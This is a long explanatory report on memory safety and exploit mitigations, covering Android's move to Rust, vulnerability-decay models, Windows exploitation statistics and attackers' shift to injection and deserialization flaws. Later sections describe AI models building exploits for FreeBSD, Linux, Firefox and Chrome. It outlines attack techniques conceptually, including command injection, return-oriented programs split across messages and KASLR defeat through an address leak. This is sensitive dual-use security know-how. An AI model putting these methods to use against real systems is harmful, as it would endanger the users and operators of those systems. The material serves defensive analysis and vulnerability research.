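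An operating system also has to do things that Rust's compiler can't check, such as writing to a fixed address that controls a device. Rust allows this inside a block marked `unsafe`, where the programmer may use raw pointers like those in C. Most of the usual checks still apply inside the block. Vander Stoep estimates that `unsafe` blocks contain about 4% of Android's Rust code. Programmers usually wrap such a block in a function that safe code can call, so a reviewer can check the function without reading the whole program. A mistake in the block can still corrupt objects that only safe code uses. Carlini and colleagues point out that Java and Python also have ways around their memory protections, such as Python's ctypes module, which gives a program direct access to memory.

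Calling code written in another language is also a risk. A C library shares memory with the Rust program that calls it, so an overflow in the library can overwrite the Rust program's data.

### The fall in Android's memory-safety bugs

In 2019, memory-safety errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Microsoft and the Chromium browser project, which also have large C and C++ codebases, reported shares of about 70%, although Chromium's figure covered only its serious bugs. Google (2024) called 70% the industry norm in a review of Android's progress. Around 2019, the Android team started moving new development to memory-safe languages, and Android's share fell. The table combines Google's figures with a count for 2019 from The Hacker News.

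| Year | Memory-safety share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory-safety vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | Under 20% | – |

These figures cover vulnerabilities that people found, whether or not anyone exploited them. The memory-safety share can also fall because other kinds of bug become more common. If the shares and counts describe the same set of vulnerabilities, Android had about 70 other vulnerabilities in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. If the number of others had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2024 would have been 34% instead of 24%. The drop of about 84% in the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities is therefore better evidence of progress than the drop in their share.

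Memory-safe languages may not account for all of the improvement. Google was also making its C and C++ code safer during these years, and suggested that this might explain why the results were even better than its simulation had predicted.

### Why changing only new code worked

Android's developers kept most of the old code, and in 2024 most of the code was still memory-unsafe. The number of vulnerabilities fell anyway because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. People gradually find and fix the ones in older code.

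Google models the number of vulnerabilities left in aging code as exponential decay. If a vulnerability survives for λ years on average, the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/λ). Google's simulation used an average of 2.5 years, which leaves e^(−2), or 13.5%, after five years. New code therefore has 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code, which matches the figure Google gives for Android and Chromium. A 2022 study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which lower the ratio to 3.4 and imply an average of about 4.1 years.

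Suppose a project's developers add 400 vulnerabilities a year, and each one survives for 2.5 years on average. The total settles at 400 × 2.5 = 1,000, when as many are removed each year as are added. If the developers then stop adding any, about 135 will be left after five years and 18 after ten, even if nobody rewrites the old code. Rewriting a line of five-year-old code in a safe language would remove only about a seventh as many vulnerabilities as writing a new line in that language would prevent.

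No large project can switch languages all at once, so Google's simulation spread the change over ten years while the code base doubled every six years. The amount of memory-unsafe code still grew, but the number of vulnerabilities fell because new unsafe code made up a shrinking share of the total.

One weakness of the model is that researchers can measure the lifetimes only of vulnerabilities that someone has found. A few very old bugs, such as the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, are consistent with the model, because with an average lifetime of 4.1 years, about one vulnerability in 700 would last 27 years. But Carlini and colleagues wrote that many of the bugs Claude Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. If old bugs turn out to be common, C code may seem to have become safer with age only because older search methods missed the bugs that remain.

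Better methods for finding bugs would help attackers as well as defenders, and finding a bug reduces its harm only if someone fixes it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026).

### Is Rust a thousand times safer?

Vander Stoep reported that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. He put the historical density for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines. That is 5,000 times higher, though he claimed only a reduction of over 1,000 times.

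One bug is a very small sample. If the Rust code had been expected to produce 5.6 vulnerabilities by then, there would still have been a 2.5% chance of finding one or none. Using 5.6 instead of one lowers the ratio to about 900, so chance can't explain most of the difference.

People have also had less time to find bugs in the Rust code. Google's decay model gives a rough estimate of the effect. In year-old code, people would have found about a third of the vulnerabilities if the average vulnerability lifetime is 2.5 years, and about a fifth if it is 4.1 years. The true density in Rust might therefore be three to five times the measured one. It could be higher still if researchers look less hard at Rust than at C, or if its remaining bugs are harder to find.

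The effect of newer code and different tasks is harder to estimate. Vander Stoep does not specify which C and C++ components or years the figure of 1,000 covers. Some of that code probably predates Google's current testing, so new C++ from the same engineers might have a much lower density. The choice of tasks could bias the comparison in either direction. A new, self-contained component may be easier to write safely than a change to an old one, but developers may also choose Rust for especially dangerous jobs. Google used Rust to receive and parse files that Apple devices send to Android's Quick Share, because parsing bugs are a common source of serious vulnerabilities.

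Vander Stoep compared development quality more closely, using Rust and C++ changes of similar size from Android's own developers, many of whom worked in both languages. The team undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions. These results suggest that the Rust code was better in general, although the developers may have used the two languages for different work. They don't test the thousandfold claim, because teams undo changes for many reasons besides memory errors.

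Suppose chance made the ratio five times too high, shorter scrutiny another five times, and newer code and easier tasks together another ten times. Correcting for all of these would divide the ratio by 250, reducing it from 5,000 to 20. These allowances are guesses, though fairly generous ones, and Rust would still have only a twentieth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line. The compiler's checks are an obvious explanation for a gap of that size.

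The evidence about `unsafe` Rust is weaker. Vander Stoep argues that a line of it is much less likely to contain a bug than a line of C or C++. Four percent of 5 million lines is 200,000 lines, which would contain 200 vulnerabilities at the historical C and C++ density. Google found one. But if scrutiny reduces the expected number fivefold, and newer code and easier tasks reduce it another tenfold, the expected number is only four, and finding one could easily be luck.

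### Two memory errors in Rust programs

The one bug in Google's count was CVE-2025-48530, a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an AVIF image decoder. (A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded vulnerability.) The Hacker News reports that the bug was in `unsafe` Rust, had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10, and could have let an attacker run code remotely. Google found it before the code reached a public release.

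An attacker could not have exploited the bug on a phone that used Scudo, Android's default memory manager for the heap. Scudo puts guard pages, which the program isn't allowed to touch, around large blocks of memory. An overflow past the end of such a block hits a guard page and crashes the program before it can overwrite another object. This protection doesn't depend on a random secret. Phone makers could still choose another memory manager, but Vander Stoep wrote that Google was working with them to make Scudo mandatory. The guard pages also helped reveal the bug by turning silent corruption into a crash, but the crash report didn't identify the cause as an overflow, which slowed the engineers.

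Carlini and colleagues described a second case in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview found an out-of-bounds write in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor, a program that runs several isolated virtual machines on one physical computer. Cloud companies rely on such monitors to separate customers who don't trust one another. The error was in an unsafe operation, and it let a malicious virtual machine write outside the intended memory in the monitor's process on the host computer. An attacker could easily have used this to crash the monitor, but the model failed to write a working exploit that did more than that.

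The researchers didn't name the monitor because its developers had not yet fixed the bug. It may have been Firecracker, a monitor in Rust that Amazon Web Services (AWS) develops. This is an inference from *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an AWS security bulletin from the same day, which thanks Anthropic for reporting an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker that fits the researchers' description. A guest could change the settings of a queue it shared with the monitor even after the monitor had activated the device that used the queue. As in the ipset bug, a number changed when the program was no longer prepared for it. A user with full control of the guest could crash the monitor, or possibly run code on the host if some further conditions held.

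The faulty option in Firecracker was off by default, and AWS said that none of its own services were affected. Rust also seems to have worked well for such monitors overall. Wilhelm (2021), a researcher at Google Project Zero, judged that it prevents the large majority of the bugs found in earlier monitors written in C. He was studying KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that many monitors depend on. KVM is written in C and, unlike the monitor, can't run in a sandbox, so an attacker who takes it over compromises the whole host.

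If Carlini's account and The Hacker News are right about where the two bugs were, both were in code that the compiler had been told not to check fully. They therefore fit the definition of a memory-safe language and don't show that ordinary Rust can corrupt memory. They are still a reason for a company that adopts Rust to keep its other defenses.

### Injection flaws in memory-safe languages

A program can access memory correctly and still confuse data with commands. SQL injection can occur when a program builds a database command by joining its own text to text from a user. For example, a website might look up an account by putting the name a visitor typed between two quotation marks. If the name contains a quotation mark, the database may treat the text after it as part of the command. Memory-safe languages don't prevent this, because every memory access involved can be valid.

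Anthropic's researchers describe SQL injection and cross-site scripting as code injection "in the same spirit as memory corruption". In cross-site scripting, an attacker's text runs as a script on someone else's web page. In each case, the attacker supplies data that a system then treats as instructions. In a classic stack overflow, that system is the processor, which runs the injected bytes, whereas in SQL injection the processor runs only the program's own code and the database executes the injected command.

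Anthropic's list of published findings includes flaws of this kind in programs written in memory-safe languages. One in Ghost, a JavaScript publishing system, let a visitor without an account read anything in the database. Another let an attacker inject PHP code through a template name in Twig, a PHP library for building web pages. A third could make gitoxide, a Rust version of the Git system for managing source code, run an attacker's commands while updating part of a malicious project.

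Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text never becomes part of the command. Google regards this sort of design as the same approach it takes with Rust, and reports great success with it against cross-site scripting. In both cases, the language or library makes the dangerous operation hard to write by accident. But each design covers only one class of flaw, so a program written in Rust can still be open to SQL injection, and a safe database library doesn't check memory accesses or determine who should have administrator rights.

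### Old code and government guidance

Rewriting a large program takes years and can introduce new errors into heavily tested code. Google therefore puts most of its effort into making Rust work with existing C++ and Kotlin code. It has developed tools for this and given the Rust Foundation $1 million to help. In the first nine months of 2025, Google's own Android developers added slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++. This comparison excludes code from other companies, including phone and component makers.

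Old code therefore still needs patches, mitigations and testing. Google (2024) reports that its OSS-Fuzz service, which feeds unexpected inputs to open-source programs, helped developers find and fix over 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects. But Google argues that these methods are too expensive to keep up forever and don't give enough assurance, since heavily tested C code continues to produce vulnerabilities.

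Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) describes a serious example in Android's November 2026 security update, a heap overflow in a C++ component that creates preview images. It could let an attacker run code without any action by the phone's owner. The file has a 2017 copyright notice, though the bug itself may be newer. Google had not confirmed any attacks. The number of vulnerabilities can fall much faster in Google's source code than on people's phones, because about 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive security fixes. If those versions contain this bug, it will stay on them.

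Governments have mostly responded with advice. In 2023, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly urged software makers to publish roadmaps for moving to memory-safe languages. A roadmap lets a company start with new code and its most exposed components, much as Google did. The US agency CISA has also argued that software makers will be stuck constantly issuing fixes unless they build security into the design. This advice puts the responsibility on software makers because users can install patches but can't change the language the software is written in.

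## How much exploitation fell, and where it moved

Android's developers reduced the number of memory-safety bugs by writing new code in safer languages. DEP, ASLR and the other mitigations leave bugs in place, so a count of bugs can't show whether they work. These mitigations might reduce the share of bugs that attackers exploit, raise the cost of developing each exploit, or reduce the harm to users. Any of these can improve without the others. If exploits become ten times as expensive, criminals may give up on them while spy agencies keep paying, and the few people those agencies target may be the ones with the most to lose.

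### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

*Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements* (Weston, 2016) compares how many serious flaws Microsoft patched each year with how many attackers were known to have exploited within 30 days of the patch. The flaws let an attacker either run code remotely or gain extra privileges. The percentages below are calculated from Weston's counts.

| Year | Flaws patched | Known to be exploited | Share |
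|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 111 | 18 | 16.2% |
| 2010 | 218 | 61 | 28.0% |
| 2013 | 287 | 21 | 7.3% |
| 2015 | 414 | 18 | 4.3% |

Between 2010 and 2015, the share of patched flaws that attackers exploited fell by a factor of 6.4. The number of flaws they exploited fell by a factor of 3.4, while the number Microsoft patched rose by a factor of 1.9. Patching more flaws lowers the share even if attackers change nothing, so only the factor of 3.4 can count as a fall in exploitation. The starting year also matters, because attackers exploited the same number of flaws in 2015 as in 2007.

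The share kept falling. BornCity's *Microsoft analysis* (2019) reports that it was 2% to 3% in the years before 2019, citing a talk by Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer.

Exploitation didn't peak until 2010, although the two main mitigations came to Windows earlier, DEP in 2004 and ASLR with Windows Vista a few years later. Slow adoption may explain the delay, since DEP at first protected few programs by default and many people kept older versions of Windows for years.

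The share of known flaws that attackers exploit is hard to compare across studies. Dumitraș (2014), in *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*, used reports from security software on users' machines and found that attackers had exploited 15% of the known flaws in the products he studied, which included Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader. Google's figure for the first eight months of 2026 is 0.23%. This 65-fold difference doesn't measure improvement, because Google divided by every flaw disclosed in any product, including thousands in software that few attackers care about, and because attackers had had only a few months to exploit the newest flaws.

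### Did mitigations cause the fall?

Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* sorts exploited flaws by when the first exploit appeared. It covers only flaws that allow remote code execution, so its totals differ from Weston's. The figure of 17 below is the total minus the other two groups.

| First known exploit | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch (zero-day) | 17 | 13 |
| Within 30 days after the patch | 42 | 6 |
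| Later | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | 20 |

The number of exploited flaws fell by 50, and 46 of that drop came from the two groups where the exploit appeared after the patch. Automatic updates could have caused that decline without DEP or ASLR. An exploit that appears after a patch works only on machines that don't have the patch yet, and Microsoft's customers were installing updates sooner. Zero-days, which updates can't stop, fell the least.

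Mitigations should also make zero-day exploits harder to write, but they may not deter the people who use them. In the *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, Batchelder, Lambert and colleagues (2014) traced 16 flaws with exploits discovered between January 2012 and February 2014. Attackers first used nine of them against specific targets, often with considerable money and skill. Mitigations could have made exploits too expensive for ordinary criminals without stopping these attackers, and the table would look much the same. Microsoft credited both mitigations and faster updates.

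The types of bug that attackers exploited are more informative. Stack corruption, which includes overflows onto a return address, accounted for 54.2% of exploited remote-code flaws in Microsoft products in 2007 and 5.0% in 2013. Stack canaries might explain this drop, since they obstruct stack overflows in particular, but Batchelder and colleagues noted that programmers also had better tools for finding such overflows before release. Faster updates don't explain it, because a patch for a stack overflow protects users no better than a patch for any other bug. Use-after-free exploits became more common over the same period, partly because attackers were concentrating on browsers and similar programs, where such bugs are frequent.

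Sandboxes are another rival explanation. Dumitraș observed that the share of flaws that were exploited fell notably after the release of Internet Explorer 7 and Adobe Reader 10, which both introduced a sandbox. A sandbox could discourage exploitation by making a single flaw less useful to attackers. Internet Explorer 7 also dropped several old features that attackers could have used. Dumitraș cautioned that the effect of any one mechanism is difficult to measure when a product has several.

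The closest thing to a controlled test compares the same exploits on old and new versions of Windows. According to ZDNet, Miller found that only about 40% of the Windows zero-days that attackers had used since 2015 worked against the latest version (TechRadar gives 38%), and he credited mitigations in two out of three cases. Patches can't explain this result, because none existed when the attacks began. The result probably overstates the protection, though, because attackers whose victims run an old version have no reason to make an exploit work on a new one. With more effort, some of these exploits might have worked on the latest version too.

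Patching is also unlikely to explain the fall in Internet Explorer exploits. Weston counted eight zero-days that allowed remote code execution in 2013, four in 2014 and one in 2015, although Microsoft patched more remote-code-execution flaws in the browser in 2015 than in 2013. Attackers had a known zero-day exploit for the browser on 135 days in 2013, 45 in 2014 and six in 2015. Microsoft added protection against use-after-free errors in the middle of 2014 and a form of control-flow integrity that November. The numbers are small, but exploitation fell over the same period in which Microsoft added these defenses.

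Attackers were also moving to an easier target in the same browser, the Adobe Flash Player plug-in. Most of the top exploited flaws in 2015 and 2016 were in Flash, according to Recorded Future's *Microsoft Targeted by 8 of 10 Top Vulnerabilities in 2018*. A person visiting a malicious page in 2015 was therefore less likely to face an Internet Explorer zero-day, but not necessarily less likely to lose control of their computer.

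### The decline of network worms

Worms do visible damage on a large scale, so they give some idea of harm as well as exploitation. The Blaster worm used a buffer overflow in a Windows network service. *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005) found that it infected at least 100,000 systems in 2003. Sasser followed in the spring of 2004, and eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* calls it the last of the great network worms. Researchers continued to find flaws that a worm could have used, and exploits usually appeared within a day or two, but none led to a significant worm.

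Windows XP Service Pack 2, released that August, brought both DEP and a firewall that was on by default. The firewall is a much better explanation than DEP. It blocked unrequested connections from other machines, so a worm couldn't reach the vulnerable service, whatever kind of bug the service had. eWeek judged that the firewall's default configuration would stop just about any of these attacks. DEP was often easy to bypass on Windows XP. In eWeek's *Sasser*, a Microsoft manager credited the firewall, automatic updates and greater awareness of the need to update, and did not list DEP among the main causes.

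Large worms became rare but did not disappear. Conficker, which began spreading in 2008, infected over nine million computers, partly through USB devices, according to EBSCO's *Computer worms and viruses of the 2000s*. That is far more than the confirmed minimum for Blaster. Sophos' *Cyberthreats* (2020) dates the worm era to 2000–2004 but also lists WannaCry, from May 2017. WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and it spread itself between Windows machines through a flaw in their file-sharing service. After 13 years of DEP, a single reliable exploit still caused an international emergency. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but an update protects only the machines that have installed it. A firewall does little against such a worm inside an office network where computers are supposed to share files.

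### What an exploit costs

*Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) described a change from easily exploited stack overflows to "complex-and-expensive chains of multiple exploits". Weston's slides compare a browser exploit from 2003 with a typical one from about 2016. The older exploit was a simple stack overflow that ran injected code. The newer one had to corrupt the stored length of an array, use the array to read memory and find a library, assemble a return-oriented program from the library's code, and redirect a function call to start it. The attacker usually then had to escape from a sandbox.

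Prices give a rough idea of what this extra work costs. Weston put the market value of a working exploit at ten times that of a bare vulnerability, which suggests that most of an exploit's price is for the stage that mitigations make harder. The gap was smaller in Microsoft's own bounties for its Edge browser, which paid up to $15,000 for a previously unknown flaw with a working exploit and up to $6,000 for a good report without one. Microsoft chose these amounts, and some researchers will accept less from a software maker because the sale is legal and helps users.

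In 2013 the developer of Blackhole, a package of exploits that criminals could rent, advertised a budget of $100,000 for zero-days. Dumitraș took this as anecdotal evidence that criminals were short of them. But one criminal group that spread ransomware through such packages was reportedly making $50,000 a day in 2012, so the budget equaled two days of that group's income. Even a large price increase might not have discouraged the group. Prices also depend on demand. If more governments want to buy spyware, exploits will become more expensive even if they are no harder to write.

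Companies that sell spyware to governments can also spread the cost of an exploit over many customers. If a set of exploits costs $4 million to develop and a company uses it for 20 customers, each customer's share is $200,000, which may be less than one customer would spend developing a cheaper exploit alone. The year 2025 was the first for which Google attributed more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state espionage groups. SecurityWeek's *Google* gives the counts as 15 and 12, plus three likely cases for each.

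### Zero-days in 2025

Those attributions come from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group's annual review. The group counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The total has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, above its level before 2021. The number of known zero-days has not fallen, though more people may also be looking for them.

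About 35% of the 2025 zero-days, roughly 32 flaws, involved memory corruption, mostly use-after-free errors and out-of-bounds writes. Perfect memory safety would not have prevented the rest.

Browsers accounted for less than 10%, a historical low and a marked drop from 2021 and 2022. In 2019, Ben Hawkes, then head of Google Project Zero, had argued that browser mitigations had stalled and that exploit developers were ahead, according to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*. Charrier and colleagues took the drop as a sign that browser hardening was working, but added that attackers had become better at hiding, which would also lower the count.

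Better concealment could greatly reduce the number of zero-days that researchers detect. If attackers use 20 browser zero-days in a year and researchers detect 80% of them, the count is 16. If researchers detect only 40% of the same 20, the count is eight, and browsers appear twice as safe. The count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether browsers became harder to exploit or attackers got better at hiding.

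The exploits that researchers found offer some independent evidence that defenses improved. Every browser sandbox escape from 2025 relied on a weakness specific to the operating system or hardware underneath, such as a flaw in the software that controls one maker's graphics chip, rather than a general weakness in the sandbox itself. An exploit for one maker's chip doesn't work on devices with another's, so it reaches fewer victims.

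Stronger defenses on phones can raise the count of zero-days, because attackers may need to combine more flaws to reach the same goal. The number of mobile zero-days went from 17 in 2023 to nine in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and several of the exploit chains found in 2025 used three or more flaws. Fifteen flaws could mean 15 attacks that needed one flaw each or five that needed three each, and the second would be better for defenders. Researchers also recovered more complete chains in 2025 than before, which raised the count without any change in what attackers did.

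### Displacement

Displacement occurs when a defense leads attackers to switch to another target or method. If browser defenses prevent 100 attacks and the same attackers carry out 60 on other products instead, the net reduction is 40, although someone who counted only browser attacks would report a reduction of 100.

Exploit kits such as Blackhole are an early example of attackers changing methods. In 2010, most detections of the kits' exploits involved memory-safety flaws. By 2013, flaws in the Java browser plug-in made up 84.6% to 98.5% of detections each month, and most of these exploits did not depend on memory errors. Batchelder and colleagues thought DEP and ASLR were a likely reason for the change, though kit makers might have chosen Java anyway because many computers had an outdated copy. The change is still better evidence of displacement than two unrelated trends would be, because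 sellers in the same business dropped one method and took up another.

Internet Explorer began to block outdated Java in August 2014, and the makers of exploit kits eventually ran short of easy targets. Duo reports that criminals launched 62 new kits in 2016, ten in 2017 and five in 2018, and that stealing passwords with phishing emails was far more effective than developing or buying an exploit. Miller (2020) wrote that many attackers had turned from exploits to phishing and other ways of tricking people. Software defenses therefore succeeded against exploit kits but only partly protected users.

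Attackers still use exploits where exploitation remains easy. Charrier and colleagues report that in the breaches Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated, attackers got in through exploits more often than through phishing, stolen passwords, or any other method. This is consistent with Miller's data, which covered Microsoft's systems software. Companies also run a lot of other software, much of it with weaker defenses.

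Of the 90 zero-days in 2025, 43 were in products for businesses, a record 48%. About half of these were in security and networking products, such as firewalls and the devices that let employees connect from home. These devices are reachable from the Internet and have privileged access to the network behind them. Most can't run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers, so the true number of attacks on them is probably higher than the number detected.

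Attackers often don't need memory corruption to take over such a device, because they can use command injection instead. This works like SQL injection, except that the attacker's text becomes part of a command to the operating system rather than to a database. Suppose a firewall's settings page tests a connection by running a network command followed by whatever address the administrator types. If the program doesn't check the text, an attacker can type a character that ends the first command and then add a second one, and the device will run both. Defenses against memory corruption don't stop this, because no memory error occurs.

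Deserialization attacks reuse a program's existing code, as return-oriented programming does, but they don't require a memory error or knowledge of memory addresses. A program serializes an object by turning it into a string of bytes to store or send, and deserializes it by rebuilding it from those bytes. In some languages, including Java, rebuilding an object can run code that belongs to it. An attacker who supplies the bytes can choose objects whose code, run in sequence, does harm.

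In late 2025, Google's researchers found a complete example in an exploit for a SonicWall remote-access device. The exploit first obtained an administrator's session through a weakness in how the device generated login tokens. The device's web application sent serialized Java objects to the user's browser and accepted them back without checking for changes, so the exploit returned a forged object that ran commands with limited privileges. It then gained full control through a zero-day in a separate Python service, which ran files without checking who had made them. None of the three flaws was a memory error, and Java and Python are both memory-safe. SonicWall had already fixed the second flaw by encrypting the objects with a random key, but that defense would fail if another bug leaked the key.

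It is harder to show that browser and phone defenses drove attackers to these devices. Charrier and colleagues expect attackers to seek new targets as browsers and phones become harder to exploit, but annual counts don't track individual attackers from one product to another. Businesses also use more of these devices than before, which would attract attackers even if browsers had stayed easy to exploit. Spyware companies kept attacking phones and browsers, using more flaws in each exploit chain, because their customers want the contents of a particular person's phone, which breaking into a company's firewall would not provide.

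Some spyware makers found a weaker component on the phone. One exploit hid in an image file and attacked a C++ library that a Samsung system service used to scan pictures. The service did not sandbox the library, and Samsung had built it without control-flow integrity. The attackers had to get around ASLR, but a single out-of-bounds write then gave them access to all the photos and videos in the phone's shared media store. That may be enough for surveillance, and it did not require a longer exploit chain to take over the whole phone.

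Exploitation rose again in 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarizes newer Google data showing that attackers exploited 141 flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose from about 11 to about 18. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, so flaws that were already public accounted for more than half of the increase. Google's researchers suggested that attackers may be using AI tools to turn patches and public descriptions into exploits more quickly. An AI research agent had discovered one of the exploited flaws, a command injection in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven days.

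## Mitigations that slow attackers and mitigations that stop them

If attackers can use AI tools to write exploits faster, mitigations that add friction will lose more of their value than mitigations that act as barriers. Friction adds work to a step of an attack but leaves the step possible. For example, a size limit might force the attacker to deliver an exploit in six pieces instead of one. A barrier removes the step, so the attacker needs another flaw or another route. A guard page is a barrier to an overflow that runs off the end of a block of memory, because the program crashes there however long the attacker works on the exploit.

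Suppose friction adds 200 hours of expert work to an exploit, at $100 an hour. The extra $20,000 will deter a criminal who expects to make $15,000 from the exploit, but not if a language model can do the same work for $500. A barrier with no way around it stops the criminal however little the work costs. If another flaw would let the attacker get around the barrier, the cost depends on finding that flaw. When each search costs $50 and one in 400 finds a suitable flaw, the attacker can expect to spend $20,000. Cheaper searches reduce this cost too, but the defender can run the same searches and fix the flaws they turn up.

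Carlini and colleagues distinguished mitigations that slow attackers from those that stop them in their April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. They expected mitigations that only slow attackers to become much weaker against anyone with such a model, because language models "grind through these tedious steps quickly" when run at large scale. They named kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR) and W^X as hard barriers that would stay important. Anthropic was testing its own product, and fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found had been fixed by then, so outsiders could check very little at first.

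### Firefox and the price of labor

Anthropic had asked an earlier model, Opus 4.6, to write exploits for flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times and gained control of a processor register, a step towards a working exploit, 29 more times. These figures count attempts, not separate flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in Firefox 148. ThreatCluster's *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, a repost of Anthropic's account of one of the Opus 4.6 exploits, gives about 350 attempts. If Mythos Preview made as many, about half of them succeeded.

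The target was a test program that imitated the process in which Firefox runs web pages, without the browser's sandbox or other defenses. The test therefore measured how well each model does the laborious part of exploitation. It can't show whether the defenses in an ordinary copy of Firefox would have stopped the attacks.

Outside evaluators also saw an improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant progress on multi-step simulated attacks, where friction should matter most. Epoch AI judged the April version of Mythos Preview much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. It said some people had seen little difference because they tested an earlier version or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

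An experiment with a weaker model shows how much human labor was still needed. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, a researcher used Claude Opus to attack the outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. It took a week, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of his time, mostly spent noticing when the model was stuck. He chose Discord because its main window had no sandbox, so he needed two flaws instead of three. The other programs he considered had publicly known, unpatched sandbox escapes, but he had run out of patience. The sandbox deterred him only because it meant more work, and an attacker with a model that doesn't need supervision wouldn't have to spend those 20 hours.

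### The FreeBSD takeover

Mythos Preview also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. Nobody helped it after the initial request. The server, which runs inside the kernel, copied up to 400 bytes of an incoming message into a stack buffer with only 96 bytes of room left. The excess could overwrite the return address, letting an attacker anywhere on the Internet take full control of the machine without an account.

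This attack didn't have to bypass the two modern mitigations that mattered most, because both were absent. FreeBSD's compiler setting added stack canaries only to functions with arrays of characters, and the programmer had declared this buffer as an array of integers. FreeBSD also loaded its kernel at the same address every time, so the model didn't need an information leak to find code to reuse.

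The remaining obstacles were mostly friction. The server rejected any message that lacked the correct value, one of about four billion possibilities, but it gave anyone who asked most of the information needed to work out that value. The model's return-oriented program was over 1,000 bytes long and each message had room for only 200, so the model split the program across six messages. W^X would not have stopped the exploit either, because it reused existing code. Without randomized addresses, even W^X, which Carlini and colleagues call a hard barrier, only forces the attacker to write a longer program.

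Carlini and colleagues admitted that they might have assumed from the source code alone that a canary made the flaw unexploitable. A list of a system's mitigations is therefore a poor guide to whether they cover a particular function. The case has some outside support, since the flaw has a public CVE number and an independent security company got Opus 4.6 to exploit it, though only with human guidance.

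### Linux in April and October

Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that allowed out-of-bounds writes, and an attacker could trigger many of them remotely. After several thousand scans, the model had not turned any of them into a remote takeover. Carlini and colleagues credited the kernel's layered defenses, but they didn't test which layer had stopped the model, so this result doesn't show that KASLR was responsible.

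The model did better when it started with an ordinary user's account. In nearly a dozen cases it chained two, three or sometimes four flaws to gain root access, which is full control of the system. A single flaw usually allowed only one forbidden action, such as reading kernel memory or writing to it. Because of KASLR, the model first needed a flaw that revealed a kernel address. In one case the kernel deliberately gave an ordinary program such an address, so the leak involved no memory error.

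In another test, the model worked from Linux flaws that were already public and patched. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. One exploit had to get past a check on what the kernel copies to ordinary programs. The flaw let the model read one byte at a time from any kernel address, but the check blocked the most useful data. The model found everything it needed in three kinds of memory that the check exempted. Using a second flaw as well, it gained root access in under a day for less than $2,000. The check made the exploit far more intricate but did not prevent it. The exploit also required a networking permission, and withholding that permission from ordinary users, as most hardened machines do, would have been simpler and more effective.

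The remote failure did not last long. On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks built by an unreleased model, including a remote takeover of Linux that required no user action. According to IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel*, the takeover worked against servers that accepted Multipath TCP, an extension that lets one connection use several network paths. The attack used the same use-after-free for two steps. It first made the kernel send back extra memory until a reply contained a kernel address, which took 48 minutes in the demonstration. It then diverted control to existing kernel functions and ran a command as root, which took five more minutes.

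Defeating KASLR took about nine-tenths of the running time, but still less than an hour. A wrong guess at a kernel address often crashes the machine, but here a failed attempt only broke the connection, so the attacker could keep trying. The October exploit used a different model, and the April flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the two results don't show how much the model alone had improved.

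### When a barrier means one more flaw

One leaked address defeats KASLR, so in practice it is a barrier only in that the attacker needs one more flaw. That was a good defense when suitable flaws were rare. If an attacker needs three kinds of flaw and has a 10% chance of finding each within the budget, the chance of finding all three is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If the chance of finding each is 90%, the chance of finding all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. Both figures assume that the attacker needs a separate flaw for each job, but the Multipath TCP flaw did two jobs.

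A sandbox can lose value in the same way. In October's attack on Chrome, described in IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali contro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows*, the model used two flaws to take over the process that draws web pages, and one of them also gave it what it needed to defeat ASLR. It used two more to escape the sandbox. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that Google assigned CVE numbers to 62 of Anthropic's findings in Chrome, including 21 flaws that could compromise the page-drawing process and 13 sandbox escapes. If a patch closed one sandbox escape, an attacker who had all of these flaws could try another.

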